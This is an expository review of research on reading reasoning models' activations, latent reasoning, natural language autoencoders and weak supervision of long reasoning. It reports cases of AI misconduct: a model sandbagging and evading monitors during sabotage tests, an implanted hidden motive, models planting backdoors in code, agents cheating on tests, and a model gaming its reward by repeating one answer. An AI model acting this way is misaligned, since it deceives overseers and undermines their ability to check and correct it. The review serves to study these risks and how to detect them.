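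None of this shows that a model uses the information when it decides whether to continue. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, offer causal evidence for one narrow case. They trained a model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism, could stop the model from verifying its own answers.

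### Stopping early

The direct way to find out whether the remaining reasoning is unnecessary is to leave it out and mark the answers. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a probe reached a chosen level of confidence, 95 per cent in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire gives these results:

| Model | Test | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of accuracy with full reasoning |
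|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

(The abstract reports a saving of up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux, but the paper's detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 agree with the table.) On the recall questions, about two thirds of the reasoning was nearly unnecessary. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 lost about one in 30 of its right answers and GPT-OSS lost about one in 20. The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question.

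Zhang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning when their probe classified an intermediate answer as correct, which saved up to 24 per cent of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Xu and colleagues checked the first five tokens for a confident answer to decide whether to skip the reasoning altogether. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it for 16 per cent of the commonsense questions, 12 per cent of the MMLU questions and none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy hardly changed. The savings were modest, but the method skipped reasoning only where the model probably had the answer stored.

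Token savings are also a narrow test of reasoning's usefulness. Scalena and colleagues note that the text after the commitment boundary might improve the model's calibration or help it with follow-up questions, though they measured neither. A person who has to check an answer may also need that text, even if the model no longer does.

In their own test of early stopping, the results depended heavily on the task. They trained a probe on one set of mathematics problems to detect when a model had reached its final answer. On new problems from that set, GPT-OSS 20B kept 98 per cent of its accuracy while writing 26 per cent less, when stopping required the probe to detect a final answer at five sentences in a row. On logic puzzles, where two in a row were enough, stopping early cut the reasoning by only 6 per cent and lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 per cent. Confident wrong guesses are especially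 common in these puzzles, and if the probe classifies one as the final answer, the model is stopped just before it would have found the error.

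## Hidden states that carry results the written reasoning does not state

Stopping a model early works only if its activations already agree with the answer it would eventually write. But written reasoning sometimes ends in a wrong answer even though, some researchers argue, the model's hidden states contained what it needed to get it right. If so, people could get more from a model's activations than from its text.

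### Copying a hidden state into another run

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes, as in the experiments on Leela's look-ahead. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) applies it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one run, the model solves a problem step by step, and the researchers save its activations at every token. In a second run, the model gets the same problem but is told to give only the final number. The researchers replace the activations at the last token of this prompt, in one layer, with those from a single token of the first run. The later layers process the replacement, and the model continues as usual.

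Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7 per cent with direct answers. With patching, at least one replacement led to the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems, including 205 of the 211 on which the written reasoning had failed. But a typical problem had roughly 2,700 possible replacements (about 170 tokens in 16 layers), and the researchers needed the correct answer to know which ones had worked, so a user without the answer could not identify them.

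After a patch, the model was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out full reasoning despite the instruction. When it gave only a number, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, hardly more often than with no patch. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent for those from the last quarter, although the model had usually not reached an answer that early. Roughly nine in ten of the successful patches from the first quarter led the model to write at least some steps, so most of these patches seem to have started a calculation rather than delivered its result.

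The content of the activations mattered. Random vectors of the same length reproduced only 20.7 per cent of the successes, so merely disturbing the model accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

### A direction for each question

A follow-up study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), extended the method to 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. The researchers patched in the state from each token of the written reasoning, this time only in late layers. They labelled a state *recovering* if the model then gave the correct answer and *failed* otherwise. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 17 per cent of the states were recovering. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds on new questions from the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.84.

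For each question q, the researchers averaged the recovering states to get c_q⁺ and the failed states to get c_q⁻. They then combined the averages into a direction:

$$d_q(\lambda)=\lVert c_q^+\rVert\,\frac{c_q^+-\lambda c_q^-}{\lVert c_q^+-\lambda c_q^-\rVert}$$

Subtracting part of the failed average moves the direction away from states that lead to wrong answers. The number λ sets how much to subtract, and 0.5 worked best. The rest of the formula only rescales the result to the length of c_q⁺. Before the model wrote anything in the direct-answer run, the researchers rotated its last hidden state to point along d_q, without changing the state's length. They did this once per question, in layer 29 of 32.

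They also averaged the directions of all the questions in a task to get one *task-level direction*. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the 25 tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 197 |
| Rotation towards the recovering average | 80% | 17 |
| Rotation towards the question's own direction, λ = 0.5 | 85% | 19 |
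| Rotation towards the failed average | 9% | 4 |
| Rotation towards the task-level direction | 46% | 8 |

In one problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100. The model's direct answer was 121. After the rotation it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71", having halved the 100 without writing that step. The rotation produced the right answer to 64 per cent of the questions that the model got wrong both directly and with written reasoning.

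### Where the right answer comes from

The researchers built each direction from a completed reasoning run, and they sorted the run's states, about 185 per question, by comparing the resulting answers with the correct one. Both the run and the sorting could have carried the answer into the direct-answer run, so these figures may not show that the model could have answered most of the questions almost at once.

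Suppose a question has the answer "true", and the reasoning run contains 100 states that push the model towards "true" and 100 that push it towards "false", for reasons unrelated to the question. Sorting the states by the correct answer puts the first 100 in the recovering group. Their average pushes the model towards "true", so the rotated run answers correctly. The same procedure would give the correct answer to every true-or-false question, even if the model had no information relevant to any of them.

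For any given option, some late-layer state almost certainly makes the model output it, because the last layers convert states into tokens. The hard part is finding the state that produces the right option. Selecting one of four equally likely options takes two bits of information, which 185 comparisons with the correct answer can easily supply. The sorting could also explain how the directions outperformed the written reasoning they came from, because the 69 per cent comes from one ungraded attempt per question, while each direction draws on many graded attempts.

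The task-level result supports this explanation. Averaging the directions would preserve their effect if they mainly made the model think harder about this kind of problem, but would cancel it if they mainly carried answers, because directions towards A would be mixed with directions towards B and C. The average direction produced no overall gain, even on the questions used to compute it. The researchers' first attempt to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone, without the reasoning run or the correct answer, also produced no overall gain. In the weak-to-strong experiments, a few labelled examples could select a concept for a whole task, but here no single, easily obtained direction worked for a whole task.

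Arithmetic is an exception. The task-level direction raised accuracy from 9 to 32 per cent on GSM8K and from almost zero to 48 per cent on Multistep Arithmetic. Sorting is also a less plausible explanation for these tasks, because a state unrelated to the problem would rarely push the model towards the right number. With the questions' own directions, however, the model still worked out the answers in writing, only more briefly, using an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on Multistep Arithmetic.

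Mehrafarin and Konstas interpret their result to mean that a direction leading to the correct answer exists for most questions, and that a long chain of thought is not the shortest route to it. The experiment supports both claims, since changing one hidden state once was enough to reach the correct answer, and the shorter solutions suggest that much of the usual text is dispensable. The researchers state that they used the correct answers to find the directions, and they propose training a model to predict the directions instead. Until such a model works, the results do not show that the answers were represented in the activations from the question alone. A useful control would build directions towards a chosen wrong option. If these steered the model just as reliably, the directions would be carrying whichever answer the researchers had selected.

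### Reasoning in continuous hidden states

Developers can also train a model to feed its own hidden states back to itself. An ordinary model converts its last hidden state into one token before the next pass, whereas a model that reasons in *continuous hidden states* uses the state itself as the next input, without writing a token. Like written reasoning, this gives the model more sequential steps, but it can pass much more information from one step to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. However, people can no longer read the intermediate steps.

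Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied whether such a model still goes through the steps a written solution would contain. They used CODI, a method that trains one network as both teacher and student. The network writes out its reasoning when it acts as the teacher, and when it acts as the student it produces a fixed number of hidden states (six in the main experiments) before answering. The student is trained to answer correctly and to match the teacher's activations just before the answer.

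The task was a chain of small calculations. Starting with the first input, the model multiplies the current result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 5, because 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, and the final result is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

With two calculations in the chain, the researchers could read the intermediate result in all six hidden states, but patching showed that the early states mattered most. When the researchers changed the second input, restoring the original activations at the marker just before the six states could bring accuracy back to 100 per cent. Restoring the later states had no effect, although the intermediate result was still readable there. The last input took a separate route, directly to the position where the model answers.

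With three calculations, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two appeared, even in chains of 31. Increasing the number of hidden states to 20 did not make the missing results appear.

This could work because many of the calculations destroy information. For example, if the current result is multiplied by 10, the new result can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, whatever the current result was. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose some information in this way, so the answer usually depends mostly on the last few inputs. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41 instead, no calculation lost information. Accuracy fell sharply, and the last intermediate result could no longer be read from the hidden states. The pattern was similar in a second task where they directly controlled how many steps lost information.

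The main model had only three layers and was trained only on this task, so the results may not hold for large models that reason in hidden states. They show that a network can have room for more steps without learning to use it, and that a correct answer does not guarantee a readable sequence of intermediate results.

### Does the reasoning take place in the text?

Wenshuo Wang's position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues more broadly that ordinary models, too, do their reasoning in hidden states. It compares three hypotheses about what mainly produces the benefits of multi-step reasoning: the path of the hidden states, the content of the written text, or the additional computation alone.

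Wang favours the hidden states for three reasons. Written reasoning often leaves out or misstates what determined the answer. Hidden states can contain information about the answer before the text does. Changing specific hidden states can also improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, and the amount of computation alone does not explain this improvement.

Wang argues for a weaker claim than the title suggests. Wang calls the view a default working hypothesis rather than a verdict for every task, and concedes that many of the supporting experiments also changed the amount of computation. Wang also accepts that meaningless filler can replace some written reasoning, which favours the third hypothesis, and that the text does carry the reasoning in systems that force the answer to depend on it.

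Written reasoning can be essential even when a model's hidden states contain intermediate results, because hidden states produce every written step. When a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, an ordinary transformer still has to write down intermediate results, no matter how much it computes within each pass.

The digit-counting task, in which the answer became readable only after the last written step, supports the same conclusion. Scalena and colleagues also found that altering numbers in mathematics solutions changed many of the answers. Their experiment is close to the kind of test that Wang says would favour the text, since it changes the content but keeps the length about the same. Wang's view fits long calculations much less well than questions a model can answer from memory, and many of the cases in which the answer was readable early involve questions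 answerable from memory.

### Language models that describe activations

A probe can detect only what its training labels define, so a more flexible tool might find information that the text leaves out. One such tool is an *activation oracle*, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know, such as whether a text is positive or which instructions the other model had received. They also train it to predict the words around the token that the activations came from. It can then answer questions that were not part of its training.

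A common test uses a model trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Activation oracles can often identify the word, even though they were trained only on activations from the model before it learned the word.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no questions or answers for its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbaliser* V, turns an activation h into a description. The other, the *reconstructor* R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, which in the version that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)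 uses means maximising

$$-\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

up to a constant factor.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, without seeing the data that had implanted it. They succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. This is real progress, although most attempts still failed. NLA descriptions of Claude's activations also suggested that it suspected a test during 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations examined.

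### When the decoder works out the answer itself

A decoder that is itself a language model, such as an activation oracle, can compute results that are missing from the activations it reads. Suppose a model has read "17 × 24" and its activations encode the two numbers and the multiplication sign, but no layer has computed the product. An activation oracle might still answer 408 by doing the multiplication itself, so its correct answer would not show whether the first model had computed the product. This risk is much smaller with a linear probe, which can do very little computation of its own.

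The same doubt applies to the suspicion of being tested. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so if the activations represent a contrived situation, it might conclude for itself that the situation is a test. The low rate in ordinary conversations does not rule this out, because those conversations probably look less contrived.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related objection, called *text inversion*, that a decoder may just rewrite the text the model is processing. Training encourages this somewhat. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both copies first train on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text. The reconstructor also consists of the same early layers that produced the activation, so it could repeat much of the original computation if given a good enough summary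 of the text. It could then accurately reconstruct an activation that contained 408 from a description that mentioned only "17 × 24", so a good reconstruction score does not show that the description includes what the model worked out.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses an experiment by Chalnev in which a decoder described activations. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. The descriptions left out information that the activations contained.

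Anthropic acknowledges that NLA descriptions can be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Researchers can check claims about the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm findings with other methods.

The Taboo models allow a better check because the secret is in the weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from each Taboo model's activations. Decoding the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the decoder could not have guessed the word from hints in a conversation.

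*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a check for information that comes from the text, such as the native language of an essay's author. The check prompts the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, to name the language from the essay itself, using 32 different wordings. If the model could do so, the decoder would have revealed nothing that ordinary prompting could not.

Both checks concern knowledge that the model has stored or can recognise in a text. A computed result also needs the causal test used for probes. If the decoder outputs 408 but altering the relevant activations does not affect the model's later steps, the decoder may have done the multiplication itself.

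### What a model can report and what it leaves out

A model may also have direct access to only part of what its layers compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, investigates this. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the paper finds that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a limited workspace makes selected information available to the rest of the mind.

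If that is right, a probe could find an answer in Claude's activations that Claude could not put into words, and asking more persistently would not help. It would also explain the gap between probe results and stated answers without assuming deception.

A model may also leave out things it could report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on the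 "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings show what Astra can conceal when told to, not how often it does so in normal use. They also do not show that Astra does more of its reasoning in hidden states, because a model can leave something out of its text without doing a long hidden calculation.

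OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the limits on how much a model can compute in a single pass, since harder tasks require it to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. A model could do more without writing it down if developers allowed more computation between written tokens. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses looped transformers. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

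## Supervising judgments that are reached only by long reasoning

People most need a model's judgment on hard tasks, which are also the ones that force it to write down its intermediate results. Suppose a model has written a 100,000-line program for a company. Nobody there can review it all, so they ask the model whether it is safe to run. They are assuming that a model able to produce complicated work also knows whether the work is good. Burns and colleagues offered this assumption as an intuition in their 2023 weak-to-strong study, with code as the example. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) relies on the more general assumption that a weak supervisor only has to elicit what a strong model already knows.

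### Does writing a program mean knowing whether it is safe?

Producing something can be harder than judging it, as with factoring a 300-digit number, but it can also be much easier. A beginner can write a loop that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. For decades, mathematicians could not determine whether the loop stops for every starting number.

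For a large program, the premise is more plausible for flaws that look wrong on sight, such as a password stored in the code. A model that has read many examples can probably recognise such a flaw in a single pass, so it represents the verdict "unsafe" as soon as it has read that part of the program.

A model that deliberately plants a backdoor in a program also knows about it, at least while writing. It has to keep track of the backdoor to make the surrounding code conceal it, and Christiano and colleagues count that kind of causal role as a sign of knowledge. But that knowledge is in the activations and notes of the run that wrote the program. A fresh copy of the model that reads the finished code has neither, and may have to search for the backdoor like any other reader.

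The premise fits accidental flaws least well. Suppose one part of the program assumes that another part has already checked the size of a file, which was true until the model rewrote that other part 60,000 lines later. The model could write both parts without comparing them, so it may not have formed a view on whether they still fit together. A program with 2,000 functions has about two million pairs of functions, and some flaws involve more than two functions. Finding such flaws may take an analysis as long as the writing itself.

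One working attack proves that a program is unsafe, but a program is safe only if no attack works. A model may therefore be able to call some programs unsafe at once, but need a long analysis before it has good grounds for calling any program safe.

### Verdicts with and without written reasoning

A July 2026 experiment compared several ways of getting a verdict from the same model. Three open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters read transcripts of stronger AI agents, mostly doing programming tasks, and judged whether the agent had cheated, for instance by writing a file that passed an automatic test without doing the task. The experimenters recorded each model's immediate yes-or-no verdict, trained a probe on its activations, decoded the activations into descriptions with a natural language autoencoder, and let the model write out its reasoning.

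The descriptions, the model's written reasoning and the probe could all reveal cheating that the immediate verdict missed. The descriptions worked best when they came from the token at which the model answered. Descriptions from other tokens mostly covered the local text, for example as command-line output. The probe did best overall. The written reasoning revealed more of the missed cheating than the descriptions did, although the descriptions revealed a few cases that the reasoning did not.

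The probe's success indicates that the model had already represented much of the correct verdict once it had read the transcript, even when it then gave the wrong answer. Cheating in a transcript, like the password in the code, may be recognisable without long reasoning. The experiment also relied on labelled transcripts to train the probe and the classifiers that read the descriptions and the reasoning. People would not have such labels for a kind of cheating they cannot recognise.

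Written reasoning can also make results worse. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) tests whether models can fill in missing parts of formal proofs about Rust programs. Qwen 3 generally did better than its reasoning variant. The paper suggests that long reasoning can introduce invented conditions that later steps build on. These models were completing proofs rather than judging programs, but an analysis of a program has the same weakness, since every added step can introduce an error.

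### Reading the verdict before and after the analysis

Suppose researchers have 1,000 programs, half of them unsafe, and experts have established which are which at great expense. The researchers train a probe on the model's activations just after it reads each program. On new programs of the same kind, the probe is right 55 per cent of the time. They then let the model analyse each program in writing for an hour and train a second probe on its activations at the end of the analysis, before it states a verdict. This probe is right 85 per cent of the time.

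If each probe's confidence matches its accuracy, the analysis has raised the usable information about safety from less than 0.01 to about 0.39 bits per program.

The second probe may be reading only the model's conclusion. Suppose the model's verdict is also right for 850 of the 1,000 programs. If the probe tracks that verdict exactly, it is wrong about the same 150 programs, and comparing the two would never expose an error. The researchers can test this by scoring the probe on those 150 programs alone. A probe that reads the conclusion would get none of them right, while a probe whose errors were independent of the model's would get about 127 right. Han and colleagues' results suggest the first outcome is more likely, because when their model chose a wrong exam answer, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer.

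A different probe might detect an error in the analysis. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, before a 14-billion-parameter model answered a question, whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.92 on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall, and 0.69 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. When they trained it on science questions from another test, it still reached 0.89 on SciQ, but on GSM8K, where the model had yet to do the calculations, it reached only 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

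Reading the activations after the reasoning seems to work better for mathematics. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a model's answer was right from its last hidden state after it had written a solution. Trained on one set of competition problems, the network had an AUROC of 0.83 on a harder set. The two studies used different models and problems, so the comparison is loose. But the hidden state after a finished solution evidently contains some information about whether the answer is right, and such a probe could flag some of the 150 wrong verdicts for a person to examine. It could identify the right verdict only when there are just two options, as there are here.

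### What weak labels can still select

When a verdict takes an hour of analysis, labels from a weak supervisor cannot select it from among the concepts the model already has. They can still select how the model reports what it finds. Suppose the model reaches the right conclusion about a program with probability c and reports its conclusion honestly with probability r, and that the two are independent. With only two possible verdicts, the reported verdict is right with probability

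$$cr+(1-c)(1-r)$$

The second term covers cases in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion, misreports it, and so happens to give the right verdict. With c = 0.85 and r = 0.9, the reports are right 78 per cent of the time. Training that makes the model completely honest raises this to 85 per cent but no higher, because honesty does not improve the analysis.

Honest reporting is a better target for weak labels than the verdict because it is the same behaviour on easy and hard questions. People can train it on programs small enough to check, where an honest report is usually also correct. The earlier bit count implies that random mistakes in their labels matter little. If the model already distinguishes "what I concluded" from "what I could say instead", a few hundred labels might be enough to select the first. The labels cannot show whether the honest reporting generalises to programs that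 nobody can check.

Training on weak labels might also pick out a model's sense of whether an argument is sound. Checking whether one step follows from the previous ones is often quick, so a model may represent the answer at once even when the whole argument took an hour. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies this idea to biology by training a model to judge individual reasoning steps, using only the more useful labels from a noisy set. But such a judge has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound steps, it will reject at least one step in 87 per cent of flawless 200-step arguments. An argument whose steps are all sound can also omit something important, such as a part of the program that the model never examined.

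### Reasoning about what the evaluator will accept

The labels are equally consistent with a model that predicts which verdict the evaluator will accept instead of working out whether the program is safe. This is the human simulator problem again, except that the model can now use its hour of reasoning to predict the evaluator.

One argument for expecting models to be honest is that honesty takes less computation. A strategic model has to find the truth and then decide what to say, whereas an honest one can stop after the first step. This argument is reasonable for stored answers, which the model can find with almost no computation, but much weaker for answers it has to compute. A model that optimizes only for approval does not need to analyse 100,000 lines of code if it can predict that the evaluator will accept "safe" with a tidy report attached. Here honesty requires an hour of analysis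 and pleasing the evaluator might take a minute, so training that also rewards short reasoning would push the model away from honesty.

Random checks can make this strategy risky. Suppose the company picks 3 per cent of the model's verdicts at random, after the model has given them, and pays experts to investigate each one fully. If 100 of the verdicts are false, the chance of finding at least one is 95 per cent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a checked sample in a similar way to decide which of a weak model's labels to keep. They keep labels whose trust score is above a threshold θ. If the n checked labels above that threshold have an error rate r̂(θ), then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

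$$U(\theta)=\hat r(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 600 checked labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 5 percentage points. In their example, the chosen threshold kept 16.1 per cent of the labels, and the measured error rate stayed below the 10 per cent target. Strictly, the bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and choosing among many requires a correction. The guarantee covers only questions like those in the sample. If experts can check small programs but not large ones, a model can detect which of its verdicts might be checked, so a perfect record on small programs is weak evidence of its honesty on large ones.

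Running the analysis several times and taking the majority verdict reduces accidental mistakes. If each run is right 85 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five runs is right 97 per cent of the time. But if the model misses a certain kind of flaw every time, and this accounts for two-thirds of its errors, the majority is right for only about 90 per cent of the programs, and more runs will not help. A model that reasons about the evaluator would give the same false verdict in every run, so agreement would make it look more reliable than it is.

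People can also check the steps. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) describes a model that grades other models' reasoning about code. When the reasoning contains a factual claim, such as how a library function behaves, the grader looks it up before giving a score from 1 to 10. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a method that goes further, translating a model's written reasoning into a formal representation that verification software can check. The model still works out which details of the program matter, because such software does this badly.

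*Woodpecker Distillation* (2026) uses a weak model to find faulty steps in a strong model's reasoning. The weak model alters one step at a time, and a step counts as a likely fault if altering it redirects the later reasoning towards a correct answer. The weak model does not need to understand the whole argument, but someone has to know the correct answer, at least while developing the method.

Checking each step makes it harder for a model to present a prediction about the evaluator as an analysis of the program, because the model has to supply an analysis that passes the checks. But the checks do not show that this analysis produced the verdict. A model could select the verdict "safe" first and then assemble true statements that support it, omitting the function that makes the program unsafe.

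### Training reasoning with weak supervision

Since 2024, researchers have tried to train long reasoning from weak supervision. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, began with the simplest method, fine-tuning a strong model on a weak model's written solutions, and it worked badly. On the hard problems of the MATH dataset, the weak model, Gemma 2B, scored 11.6 per cent, and Llama 2 70B scored only 10.0 after training on its solutions. On GSM8K, the strong model scored about 29 per cent after this training, compared with 25 for the weak model. It scored 56 per cent when it was instead given four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt, with no guarantee that any was correct. The strong model could already do much of this reasoning, and training it to imitate a weaker model suppressed that ability.

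Yang and colleagues therefore had the strong model solve each problem itself, with the four examples in its prompt, and kept only the problems on which both models reached the same final answer. Training on these solutions raised the GSM8K score to as much as 60 per cent. In a second stage, they had the strong model solve each problem several times and treated its most frequent answer as correct if it came up often enough. They then trained the model on pairs of solutions, one of them from the weak model, to prefer the solution with that answer to the one without it. This stage raised one version's score from 56.0 to 64.5 per cent.

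Agreement is a useful filter for mathematics because two models rarely reach the same wrong number by chance. It is much less useful for yes-or-no verdicts. Two independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree on 58 per cent of cases, and about one in six of those shared verdicts is wrong. The method made little difference on OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems. Llama 3 70B scored 15.7 per cent after both stages and 12.5 per cent after simple imitation, a difference of ten questions out of 313.

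Later work concentrated on teachers that are weak but trained to reason at length. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned larger Qwen models on long solutions by small ones. Their measure, *reasoning gap recovered* (RGR), resembles PGR, with the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the results on the MATH test were as follows:

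| What the student trained on | Accuracy | RGR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60.2% | – |
| All solutions by a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher | 52.0% | 41% |
| All solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher | 71.2% | 58% |
| Only that teacher's wrong solutions | 70.2% | 53% |
| Only that teacher's right solutions | 79.0% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct answers | 80.2% | 100% |

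The 94 per cent highlighted in the abstract depends on an answer key to sort right solutions from wrong ones, which a supervisor of superhuman models would not have. Without the key, the same teacher achieved 58 per cent. The teachers had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning with correct answers. The smallest teacher's result shows why RGR, like PGR, needs a further comparison. Its RGR was a respectable 41 per cent because it scored only 32.2 per cent itself, but training on its solutions made the student worse than it was before training.

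The best evidence about what the student learned is that it gained 10 points from solutions that all ended in the wrong answer, so it cannot have learned mainly by copying answers. In one case, the student kept the structure of its teacher's solution but corrected the arithmetic, and its solutions to that problem grew from 307 tokens to 984. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that reasoned at length was also more useful than a 32-billion-parameter one that did not (71.2 per cent against 67.2). Training on the weak solutions seems to have made the student more likely to work step by step, which it could do better than its teacher.

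Lang and colleagues use weak labels only where the strong model needs them. When their classifier predicts that the strong model can answer a question correctly, they replace the supervisor's label with the model's own answer. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, this raised PGR from 45 to 71 per cent on SciQ and from 18 to 41 per cent on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test. They also smoothed the remaining weak labels using similar questions, which contributed less. However, all the tasks were short yes-or-no questions, and the classifier's failure to transfer to GSM8K suggests that the method would work poorly on questions the model can answer only by reasoning.

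Uzunoğlu and colleagues apply the filter after the weak teacher has finished reasoning. They use a small network to estimate, from the teacher's state at the end of each solution, whether its answer can be trusted, and they train the strong model by reinforcement learning only on the problems that pass. With a teacher that solved 4.3 per cent of AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 10.9 to 22.0 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent when it trained with correct answers. Across their mathematics experiments, the student gained 89 to 92 per cent as much over its starting score as it did from training with correct answers.

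Most of that improvement did not depend on the filter. The same student reached 19.6 per cent with randomly chosen weak labels. For an 8-billion-parameter student with the same teacher, the filter added only 0.6 points. About 31 per cent of the labels that passed the filter were still wrong. In chess, filtered labels sometimes worked better than the official solutions, partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles. The filter needs labelled problems from a related source, and it became less reliable when moved to a different type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

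Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied why poor labels can work so well. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and weakened the supervision in three ways, the first of which was to use only eight problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a great deal of mathematics improved by 29.7 points on new problems by the time its reward stopped rising, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 10.8. If each answer is a whole number below 1,000, eight answers contain about 80 bits, which is far too little to teach a model mathematics, so the training must have drawn on abilities the models already had.

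In the second experiment, they replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the answers wrong, while Llama models deteriorated at 50 per cent. In the third, they used no answer key and rewarded the model either for confidence or for agreement with the majority of its own attempts. Rewarding confidence eventually ruined every model's performance. Rewarding agreement helped only the Qwen models that specialised in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at first and then collapsed, because it had learned to satisfy the evaluator by giving the same answer every time instead of solving the problem.

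The models that failed still made varied attempts, and Llama's attempts in mathematics were more varied than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the answers, and found that Llama's often did not, even when the answer was right. They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning before reinforcement learning. It could then learn from eight problems and from majority agreement, and with extra training on mathematical text it could also learn from mostly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions mostly failed.

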